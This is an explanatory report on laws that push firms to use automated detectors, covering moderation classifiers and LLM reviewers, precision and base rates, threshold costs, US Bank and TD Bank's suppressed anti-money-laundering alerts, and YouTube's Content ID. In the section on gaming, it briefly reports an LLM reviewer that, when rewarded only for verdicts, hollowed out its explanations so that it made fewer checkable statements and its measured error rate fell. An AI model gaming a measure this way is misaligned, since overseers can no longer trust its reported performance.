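# When regulators require companies to police their own platforms with AI

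## How a legal duty turns into an automated detector

Many laws require companies to find illegal or harmful activity on the services they run. Banks have to monitor their customers' payments for signs of money laundering. Social networks and video sites have to deal with terrorist propaganda, child abuse images and pirated films, and some newer rules also cover AI chatbot companies. No workforce could review everything on a large service, so companies use detectors, which are automated systems that flag content, accounts, transactions or behaviour as probably breaking a rule. The company that bears the legal duty (the regulated firm) normally runs the detector itself. It also sets the detector's sensitivity and compiles most of the figures a regulator could use to judge whether it works.

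### From statute to software

Legislators can lead companies to automate detection in three ways. They can require detection technology explicitly, impose liability or deadlines that a large firm can manage only with automation, or require effective systems and leave the design to the firm.

Britain's rules explicitly mention detection technology. The *Statement* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends that certain services use "proactive technology", the British legal term for automated tools that look for illegal or harmful content before anyone reports it. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) proposes minimum standards of accuracy for tools that it could require by formal notice.

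Deadlines can have much the same effect without mentioning software. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the European Union's later Digital Services Act, which requires only that platforms act "expeditiously". According to Ofcom, British legislation now sets a 48-hour limit for intimate images shared without consent. A site that receives a hundred thousand complaints a day needs software to sort them in time, though one employee could handle ten.

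Liability can have a similar effect. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue against American platforms' broad immunity for what their users do, partly on the grounds that platforms can now feasibly use automated monitoring to prevent harm. If courts accepted that reasoning, a platform without automated monitoring would be in a weak legal position, even if no statute required such monitoring.

The most open-ended duties concern systems as a whole. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* refers to a duty to have "systems and processes designed to minimise the length of time" for which the most serious illegal content stays up. The firm decides how to do that. In practice the routes overlap. In September Ofcom (2026) told platforms either to have a particular tool in place against illegal intimate images by the end of the month or to prove that their own systems curb the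 spread. An inspector can establish fairly quickly whether a firm runs a given tool, but checking whether another system works just as well depends on error rates, and the firm holds that data.

### How the detectors work

Ofcom had in mind hash matching, the simplest kind of detector. Software turns an image or video into a short string of characters, called a hash or digital fingerprint, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of files that people have already judged illegal. A match means that the upload is the same file or a very close copy. According to Kayyali's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025), Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed one well-known version, PhotoDNA, in 2009 to find child sexual abuse images. Nobody has to interpret anything when a file is uploaded, so the method is about as reliable as the list it uses. But hash matching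 will miss a newly made image because its fingerprint isn't on the list yet.

Firms use classifiers to detect unlisted material. People label a large set of examples as violating or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its scores separate the two groups. The model then scores each new item by how likely it is to break the rule, and the firm acts on items that score above a threshold it has chosen. Kayyali describes how some platforms have used two thresholds for hate speech. A post that scores above the lower one goes to a human reviewer, and the platform automatically removes only posts that score above a much higher one.

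More recently, firms have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as reviewers. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of Perspective API, a widely used classifier for abusive language, as a sign of this broader shift. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a reviewer works at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The model receives an instruction, the written policy and the content, and the input can also include the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. Software extracts the probability that the model assigned to "violation", and the firm compares it with a threshold, as it would a classifier's score. These probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 because the reasoning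 has usually determined the verdict before the model states it. Liu and colleagues therefore run the model several times on the same item and combine the results.

A firm can change what such a reviewer looks for by rewriting the policy, without collecting a new training set. But the reviewer then depends on the policy's wording instead of labelled examples, and *Policy Over Purpose* identifies ambiguity in the policy as a structural vulnerability. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* by giving several models the rules of the social network Bluesky in increasing detail. With only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did; detailed rules and exceptions cut the flagging roughly in half. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two of the models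 to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts Bluesky had already moderated, each model left about half of the 177 rules uncited.

### What the firm decides

The firm usually still decides what counts as a violation, which examples train the detector, where to set the threshold, how much human review to pay for, and what to measure and publish.

The definition comes first because detectors mostly enforce platforms' own rules. Platforms do not have to assess the legality of everything they moderate. Truong and colleagues report that platforms class more than 99% of the content in the European Union's public database of moderation decisions as breaching their terms and conditions, not as illegal. Platforms' rules range from about 3,000 words at Bluesky to more than 26,000 at Meta, by Majumdar and colleagues' count. Two firms under the same statute may well be running detectors for different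 things.

Companies also choose the training data, though this choice is less visible. At Meta, according to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Whoever picks those first examples largely decides what the rule means in practice. Kayyali describes a case where the selection went wrong. The large platforms trained their terrorism detectors around organisations that the United States lists as terrorist, and that list had no far-right groups. The training data probably also included a disproportionate amount of Arabic material. After Google began using machine learning to detect terrorist content in 2017, human rights groups saw large amounts of their documentation disappear from YouTube.

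A company can, by contrast, change its confidence threshold overnight. In January 2025, with no change in the law that week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content".

Human review costs money, and when a company doesn't pay for it, the result can look like a technical limit. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, then checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were. Twitter was evidently able to remove other kinds of content, since scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely. For hateful tweets, the difference was indistinguishable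 from zero. In a simulation where software ranked tweets and people reviewed them from the top, the company's reported staffing would have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the gap to how the company allocated its resources, which seems right for that company in that year, though they had no access to its internal systems.

Companies also cite statistics that don't measure their detectors' errors. In August 2017 Google announced that over 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the previous month had come down before any human flagged them. Kayyali points out that Google did not say how many lawful videos it had removed as well. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. Both figures are shares of what the company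 removed, so they exclude material that neither the software nor any user found. A detector could therefore miss most of the propaganda on a site and still score 99%.

### Why rare violations produce mostly false alarms

Kayyali warns that a platform can tell a legislator its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures. Accuracy, strictly speaking, is the share of all decisions, to flag or to leave alone, that are correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the detector flags. A false positive is a lawful item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses.

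How far they diverge depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are violations. For example, a service might receive 1 billion uploads, of which 1 in 100,000 is illegal, and use a detector that has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful items.

| | Illegal | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 998,990,010 |

The detector catches 9,000 of the 10,000 illegal items and wrongly flags about a million lawful ones. Its precision is 9,000 divided by 1,008,990, or 0.9%. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

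In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The same detector would have a precision of 90% if 1 upload in 100 were illegal, and 99.9% on a test set that was half illegal. A vendor who tests on such a set can therefore truthfully advertise a precision much higher than the detector will have in use. For even half of the flags to be right in the original example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, a 111-fold reduction.

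Real services show the same pattern in a milder form. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and none of the classifiers they tried had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, reached high recall only at very low precision. Much of the difficulty came from posts that were rude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Given the base rate, very roughly 1 in 22 tweets in that top band was hateful. That proportion is far too low for automatic deletion, but the ranking is still quite useful to a human reviewer deciding where to start.

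Newer models have improved the trade-off between precision and recall but haven't eliminated it. Majumdar and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules. Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, meaning that every post it flagged broke the rules but it missed 88% of the posts that did. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. The sample contained only about 27 violating posts, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap in recall between Gemini and Bluesky's moderation is too wide to be due to chance. Violations were also 2,700 times as common in this sample as in the worked example.

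### What each mistake costs the firm

Where, then, will a firm put its threshold? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the standard answer, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive it in a form that is easy to follow. Let p be the probability that an item is a violation, c_FP the cost of a false positive to the firm, and c_FN the cost to the firm of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the firm acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

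(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the items scored at 0.8, for example, should turn out to be violations. Ling and Sheng note that if a detector ranks items well but its probabilities are inaccurate, the firm can test different thresholds on past data and choose the one that would have cost it least.

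Some invented figures show how the rule behaves.

| Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 50% |
| $1 | $9 | 10% |
| $1 | $99 | 1% |
| $19 | $1 | 95% |

Fines for misses account for the third row. If a regulator discovers one missed item in a thousand and fines the firm $99,000 for it, each miss costs the firm $99 on average. Deleting a lawful post costs it perhaps $1 in lost advertising and complaint handling. The firm will then delete posts that are 98% likely to be lawful, because doing so lowers its expected costs. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In the example of the billion uploads, the detector wrongly flags 111 lawful items for each illegal one it catches. Once a miss costs the firm more than 111 times as much as a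 wrongful removal, its cheapest policy is to remove all million flagged items.

Lost revenue, by contrast, makes a firm wait for more certainty before it acts. In the last row, the item is an advertiser's account worth $19 to the firm, and the firm expects to pay only $1 if it lets a fraud through. It therefore waits until it is 95% certain of fraud, the threshold Meta has used for suspected scam advertisers. The formula understates the effect of lost revenue because it assumes that correct removals cost the firm nothing, even though fraudulent advertisers also pay for ads. If removing the account loses the firm $19 whether or not the advertiser is honest, and leaving it up risks only $1, the firm does best never to act.

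Both costs in the formula are costs to the firm. c_FP barely reflects the loss to a person whose lawful post is removed, and c_FN may not reflect the loss to a scam victim. If a legislator increases only the penalty for misses, there will be fewer misses but more wrongful removals. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* uses an economic model of a platform with an imprecise filter, and concludes that the platform should face liability but that copyright holders should also have a reason to consider whether a use is lawful before they demand its removal.

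A firm's incentive to comply also depends on the penalty it expects, which may be far below the maximum in the statute. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, well below the maximum fine of 10% of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. They add that a penalty shapes incentives only if it is enforced, and that enforcement has lagged.

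### Gaming, over-removal and blind spots

A low threshold produces over-removal, in which the firm removes, blocks or reports lawful content or innocent users. In a 2025 joint declaration, free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quotes the declaration in a 2026 article and calls such failures a predictable result of having machines judge language and context at scale.

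A detector has a blind spot when it systematically misses a kind of violation, a language, a group or a channel. Unlike an ordinary false negative, a blind spot follows a pattern, so anyone who learns the pattern can exploit it. To look for one, Majumdar and colleagues selected 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not moderated but that closely resembled content it had. Human annotators judged 35% of them to be violations. The best-documented blind spots are languages. Developers have little training text for "low-resource" languages, and Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech detection particularly poor outside European languages.

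A company's detectors can wrongly remove acceptable content and miss harmful content at the same time. According to leaked Facebook documents cited by Kayyali, the company's terrorism algorithms "incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time". Another of the leaked documents reported that automation took down 0.2% of hate speech in Afghanistan. Changing the detection threshold would have eased one of these problems and worsened the other, but better training data might have helped with both.

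Gaming means improving the appearance of compliance, or exploiting the detector, without serving the rule's purpose. Users do it when they respell a forbidden word, and outsiders do it when they trigger a detector to silence a rival. A firm can do it by choosing statistics that make it look compliant. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People under pressure to raise a number find ways to raise it without improving what it used to indicate.

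Software can do this during training without any intent. Liu and colleagues at first rewarded their language-model reviewer only for reaching the correct verdict. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many of them were nearly empty. Its measured rate of factual errors also fell, but only because it made fewer statements that anyone could check.

### The case for mandates, and an early warning

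The case for requiring detection is still serious, beginning with the volume of posts. Tonneau and colleagues counted 375 million public tweets in one day and estimated that about 225,000 original tweets in the eight languages they studied were hateful. No court or police force could review that many, and a rule that relied on users' complaints would miss hateful posts that circulate among people who like them.

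The speed of removal also matters. Truong and colleagues examined how long illegal content had stayed up on five large platforms in 2024 and fed the delays into a simulated social network. In the simulation, removal within hours cut exposure sharply, but removal after more than a couple of weeks, a typical delay on most of the platforms, made almost no difference. The simulation relies on simplifying assumptions, including that illegal posts are as appealing as other posts. They also accept that faster removal may mean more mistakes.

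The firm is also better placed than anyone else to monitor its platform. It can see an account's history, contacts and other posts, as the inputs to Meta's language-model reviewer show, and it can change the product itself. Spier and Van Loo add that platforms can have financial incentives to allow bad actors, which is a reason not to rely on their goodwill. EFF, which is critical of automated moderation, says its main benefit is that fewer human moderators have to look at horrific material for low pay, though it notes that the workers who label training data face something similar.

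In 2021 the US Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency, how AI might be used against online harms ranging from fraud to hate crimes. The FTC approved a report by four votes to one in 2022, urging "great caution" about relying on AI as a policy solution. The report cited unrepresentative data and the tools' failure to recognise new phenomena or take account of context. The FTC was also concerned about surveillance, since firms need vast amounts of data to build detectors and may watch their users more closely to improve them. Language models have since eased the difficulty with context somewhat, but they haven't reduced the surveillance, and the same base rates still apply. The FTC advised lawmakers to consider concentrating on rules to keep the tools themselves from doing harm. Britain is nevertheless extending its calls for detection, with Ofcom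 planning to consult in spring 2027 on automated tools for a broader range of harms.

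## Bank transaction monitoring in the United States

Outsiders rarely learn how a company tunes its own detector. American banking is the best-documented exception, because prosecutors have published what they found in the memos, minutes and chat messages of banks that broke the law. Banks must spot suspicious transactions among billions of ordinary ones, and they have used automated detectors to do it for more than twenty years.

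Banks' duty to monitor transactions comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations. A bank must run an anti-money-laundering programme. It must also report any transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also part of the Treasury, sends examiners into nationally chartered banks to check that they comply.

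### From a payment to a report

*United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) describes the standard system. Software checks transactions against scenarios, which are rules written to catch known signs of money laundering. When one or more transactions meet a rule's conditions, the software generates an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or sends it on for investigation. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompted it.

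One of TD Bank's monitoring rules flagged personal accounts that received at least two transfers totalling $10,000 or more within five business days, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). Some banks add a statistical model to such rules. US Bank's model scored each transaction monthly on how unusual it was for that customer.

Every alert takes up an analyst's time, so the scenarios and thresholds determine a bank's wage bill as well as what it detects. Raising a threshold also leaves less evidence than ignoring alerts, because an examiner can reopen the record of a wrongly closed alert but would have to find a transaction that never triggered one among millions of others.

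### US Bank's alert quota

US Bank was the country's fifth-largest bank when its parent company accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's (2018) statement of facts. From 2004 the bank used a commercial monitoring product called SearchSpace. On the vendor's advice, it set the statistical model to produce a fixed number of alerts each month rather than an alert for everything above a given level of risk. The quota fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. Staff usually justified the cuts by saying that investigators' time was better spent on alerts from the bank's 22 rules, known as Queries, which were more likely to find something. But the bank also capped alerts from the six Queries that produced the most, which weakened that justification.

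In June 2013 the wire-transfer rules flagged over 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) also describes a rule that prevented the Queries from flagging an account again for 90 days after an alert, however suspicious its activity became and even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 concluded that this rule alone had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

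The bank knew roughly how much reportable activity its software was missing because it had been doing below-threshold testing. In these tests, investigators sample items that fell just short of triggering an alert and examine them as if the software had flagged them. If many are reportable, the bank should lower the threshold and test again until almost none are. The method is inexpensive, but it can't find anything in channels that the software doesn't cover.

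By October 2009 US Bank had tested 47 such items that year, and 17 of them (36%, though the anti-money-laundering officer's memo gave 26%) had led to suspicious activity reports. The officer warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could "very easily argue" for investigating more alerts, and that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The memo went unanswered, but after a second one the bank hired two investigators. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that between 30% and 80% of the alerts sampled over the past year had led to reports, depending on the Query.

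In April 2012 the bank stopped testing. The reason recorded in the minutes was that a "majority" of the customers caught in the tests would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but in the small sample analyzed, fewer than half had done so. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the main reason was that the tests kept finding reportable activity that the bank lacked the staff to pursue. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the OCC could ask to see them.

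A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived that July and ordered an end to the model's quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a score threshold, as regulators wanted. An examiner who looked only at the settings would have thought the system complied, but the bank had chosen a score that would reproduce the old limit, and alerts stayed at about 500 a month.

After the OCC intervened, the bank re-examined six-month stretches of past transactions without the old restrictions. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports covering $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports to suppressed alerts. Another 431 concerned money transfers by people who weren't customers, which the bank's branches had handled without running them through its software. The review produced about eleven alerts for each late report, a much lower yield than in the below-threshold tests. Those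 tests had sampled only items just below the thresholds on a few Queries, whereas the review went further below them and covered more. The bank had set its thresholds too high, but correcting them also meant paying people to investigate thousands of transactions that turned out to need no report.

The penalties overlap because the agencies credited each other's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* describes a $528 million penalty, which included a $75 million payment to the OCC. FinCEN's $185 million penalty added $70 million to that, and the Federal Reserve's added $15 million, for a total of $613 million. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. By 2018 the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, compared with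 32 investigators in 2012.

### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

Unlike US Bank, which limited the alerts its software produced, TD Bank excluded whole categories of transactions from monitoring. From about 2011, the Canadian group's American arm did not monitor domestic automated clearing house (ACH) payments, the electronic transfers behind most payrolls and bill payments. It also did not monitor most cheques or any transfers between accounts at the bank. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, or 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

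Many of those payments were probably harmless, and a bank can have good reasons to exclude a low-risk category, given how many false alarms rare violations produce. But TD had raised its own risk rating for domestic ACH to "medium" in 2012, largely because nobody was monitoring it. Staff proposed a scenario to cover it, and an executive turned them down. When a regulator later found the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated these payments low-risk. It then could not find any documents to support that, FinCEN reports. (TD pleaded guilty to the criminal charges, but it neither admits nor denies the parts of FinCEN's order that go beyond its pleas.)

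TD let the scenarios it did run become outdated. Prosecutors say that it added none between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN's order mentions a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, so TD may have stopped adding them slightly later. In 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off for eleven years. One launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved about $474 million through TD between 2018 and 2021, much of it in cash that Sze's network brought to branch counters. Sze had tried numerous banks and told investigators that TD's rules were by far the most permissive.

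Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a bank can monitor a product in name only. TD began offering it in 2017 and in 2020 added it to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, including the $10,000-in-five-days rule described above. Zelle's limit for personal customers was $10,000 in thirty days, so Zelle payments could hardly ever trigger the rule, and TD expected fewer than ten alerts a month. In July 2021 executives told the OCC, accurately, that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which gave the examiners almost no information about whether the monitoring worked.

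TD made most of these decisions to limit costs. Under what executives called a "flat cost paradigm", departments could not increase their budgets from one year to the next. The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Two senior officers cited staying within the budget as an achievement in their annual self-assessments. When staff wanted to update the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would have "no impact or lower the volume of false positives". The bank reduced false positives by watching fewer countries, not by improving its detector, which is what a reduction normally indicates.

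TD's executives also knew about the US Bank case. After it became public in February 2018, TD's Bank Secrecy Act compliance officer told an oversight committee that US Bank had ignored or discontinued its below-threshold tests, whereas TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. By then TD had effectively stopped this testing, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the threshold of one scenario out of about forty. The large penalty against US Bank did not prevent similar conduct at TD, just as the $160 million Wachovia paid in 2010, in a case that also involved capped alerts, had not prevented it at US Bank.

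TD's penalties were larger. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank agreed to pay the Justice Department a fine of $1.43 billion, forfeit $452 million, and accept an independent monitor for three years. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion. These amounts overlap too, and ABA Banking Journal (2024) puts the combined total for the four agencies at $3.1 billion, about sixteen months of the American bank's profits at the 2023 rate. TD also accepted a cap of $434 billion on the assets of its American banks (Axios, *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case*, 2024), which may well matter more to a growing bank than the fine.

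### When banks report too much

Critics of the system more often complain that it produces too many alerts and reports of little use. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. The institute has an interest in lighter duties, and the 4% figure may understate how often reports are used, because an agency can use one without telling the bank. The volume of reports is undisputed, though, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million from all types of financial institution in the 2023 fiscal year.

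The same incentives can produce both these figures and banks that suppress alerts. Before an alert exists, the bank saves money by not looking. Once an analyst has seen something odd, the bank has a record that could later prove it had "reason to suspect". Filing a report then costs little, and the law protects the bank if the customer sues over it, so a cautious bank will file. Compliance staff call this defensive reporting.

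The economist Előd Takáts modelled the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank sees an imperfect signal of whether a transaction is laundering and decides whether to report it. The government has limited capacity to investigate and relies on the reports to choose its targets. It fines the bank if it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report. Each report costs the bank something whether or not the suspicion is correct, so the bank reports when the probability of laundering, multiplied by the expected fine, exceeds that cost. This rule is similar to the threshold formula for removing posts. As fines rise, the bank reports weaker suspicions, and investigators find it harder to pick out the strong ones.

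Suppose each report costs the bank $100 (all figures here are invented). The bank has 100 transactions that are each 50% likely to be laundering, 1,000 that are 5% likely and 10,000 that are 0.5% likely. The police can investigate 100 reports, and they choose at random because all the reports look alike to them.

| Expected fine per missed case | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases the police can expect to find |
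|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| $100,000 | 11,100 | 150 | 1 or 2 |

In Takáts's model, the heaviest fine triples the number of laundering cases that the bank reports but cuts the number that the police find to almost none. In the extreme case the bank reports everything, so the police learn no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts therefore proposed lower fines, and a fee for each report to make banks more selective. The paper finds support for the model in American data, where reports multiplied as fines rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell. But other things also changed in those years, including law enforcement's greater focus on terrorism after 2001.

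Much depends on the assumption that investigators can't tell strong reports from weak ones. In practice, reports include a written account of the suspicion, and investigators often search the database for a name they already have. FinCEN's complaint about a different type of report, filed for large cash transactions, shows how much they rely on such searches. US Bank had entered the wrong beneficiary on thousands of these reports, so a search for the real beneficiary would have found nothing. A weak report can become useful years later in such a search, but it is much less useful to an agency that depends on incoming reports to discover new cases. Police also have this difficulty with poor-quality reports of child abuse images.

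Over-reporting also harms customers. At TD, an investigator would consider closing a customer's account after a certain number of reports, and when the bank began to clear its backlog of alerts in early 2019, requests to close accounts rose by 62.5%. The law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so someone who loses an account this way may never learn why and has little chance to explain. FinCEN encourages banks to consider milder steps, such as closer monitoring or limits on certain services. TD was also too slow to close some accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers received more than $5 billion in accounts that were waiting to be closed, partly because for some time only one employee reviewed requests to close retail accounts.

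### Why the checks worked late

Both banks were subject to more outside scrutiny than any social network was until recently. The Bank Secrecy Act requires an independent audit function, and supervisors' guidance calls for independent validation, in which someone who neither built nor runs the detector tests whether it finds what it should. The OCC told US Bank in 2008 that it had not properly validated its software, and in 2010 that the person who had since validated it was not independent. For the next few years the software's manager wrote the validation and had a colleague sign it, after assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The manager noted that a proper outside review would cost "tens of thousands".

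TD's internal auditors found faults, including the outdated country list, but when they reviewed the bank's risk assessment, they checked only whether controls existed, not whether staff were using them properly. For years, the bank's reviews of its coverage wrongly listed ACH payments as monitored because nobody had tested which types of transaction reached the software.

Examiners had access to the banks' records but still depended on what the banks told them. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, US Bank gave the OCC documents containing its monthly alert targets and the results of its below-threshold tests. Its officials did not explain that staffing determined the alert limits, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed alerts. The practice came to light in early 2014, when the OCC assigned a new examiner who had worked at the bank. In 2015 the OCC asked TD to improve its monitoring of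 high-risk customers. In each of the three examinations from 2017 to 2019, managers replied that new monitoring scenarios were in development, but the bank never introduced them.

TD learned the full size of its monitoring gap in 2023, when it was preparing to replace its software and compared what the old and new systems covered. The new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Between August 2023 and February 2024, according to FinCEN, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference but did not tell their regulators. The bank began to act only after one of the regulators found out. The comparison had revealed in a few months what a decade of audits had not, because it did not depend on anyone's description of the old system.

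New York has tried to make individuals answerable. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017, sets standards for testing scenarios, thresholds and data, and requires the board or a senior officer to certify each year that the bank meets them. It applies to banks with a state charter and to foreign banks' branches in New York. US Bank and TD Bank have national charters, so the rule did not cover them. Having to certify might have made their officers more careful, and a false certification would have given prosecutors a simpler case. But a certification is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and TD's compliance officer had been willing to assure the bank's own committee that the tests were taking place.

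### The rules in late 2026

Regulators are rewriting the federal rules, mainly to address over-compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN, the OCC and two other agencies proposed new programme requirements in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The proposals were still pending in late October. Under them, banks would concentrate their resources on higher-risk customers and activities, and supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones.

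This moves towards what Takáts recommended, because a bank with less to fear from a single missed report has less reason to file defensively. It would not excuse a bank that left 92% of its transactions unmonitored. It is harder to say when an examiner would recognise a failure as systemic. In April 2012 US Bank's failure looked like the end of a small monthly sampling exercise, with a plausible explanation in the minutes, and a supervisor looking for significant failures could easily have overlooked it.

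The banking agencies' guidance on validating models has a weaker legal footing than the audit requirement. In 2021 the agencies stressed that the guidance does not have the force of law when banks apply it to anti-money-laundering systems. A bank that does not validate its models breaks no rule by that alone, but supervisors can still object if its anti-money-laundering programme is inadequate.

Banks may also have less information for their detectors. In August FinCEN ended the requirement for American companies to report their real owners to the government. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that a further rule will specify what banks must do to identify the people behind their corporate customers. Shell companies were used in two of the three laundering schemes that prosecutors described at TD. In one scheme, the bank knew from the start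 that the same people had signed for all the accounts, but it filed no report for over thirteen months, until law enforcement contacted it.

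## Copyright filters on YouTube and in European law

Unlike bank customers, who never hear about the reports made on them, YouTube uploaders can dispute matches made by the platform's copyright filter, Content ID. YouTube publishes how often they do. These figures are the closest the company comes to publishing an error rate, but they are hard to interpret. A 2019 European law in effect requires most other sharing platforms to run a similar filter.

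### From reference file to claim

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over videos its users had uploaded. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), describes how the filter handles music. A rightsholder, such as a record label, supplies a reference file and states which rights it owns and in which countries. Software turns the file into an acoustic fingerprint and compares new uploads with all the fingerprints collected this way. It looks first for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, so it can also catch a new performance of the same tune. The process works like hash matching but tolerates far more alteration.

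When the software finds a match, YouTube places a claim on the video and applies the action that the rightsholder chose in advance. The rightsholder can block the video, track its viewing figures, or monetise it by collecting its advertising revenue. Rightsholders monetise over 90% of claims, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion. However, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, the company blocks any one- to three-minute Short (its vertical video format) that has an active claim, even if the rightsholder chose to monetise it.

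An uploader who objects can file a dispute, which the claimant, not YouTube, decides. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, which lapses if the claimant doesn't respond. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal. To maintain the claim, the claimant must then file a formal removal request under American copyright law. If the request succeeds, YouTube removes the video and gives the channel a "strike", a penalty on its record. The uploader can then force the claimant to choose between going to court and letting YouTube restore the video.

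### What a low dispute rate can mean

YouTube processed about 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, although only 4,454 rightsholders used it. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that software made over 99% of that year's claims without human involvement. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and 67% of those disputes ended in their favour. Uploaders who appealed after a dispute was rejected won 75% of the time.

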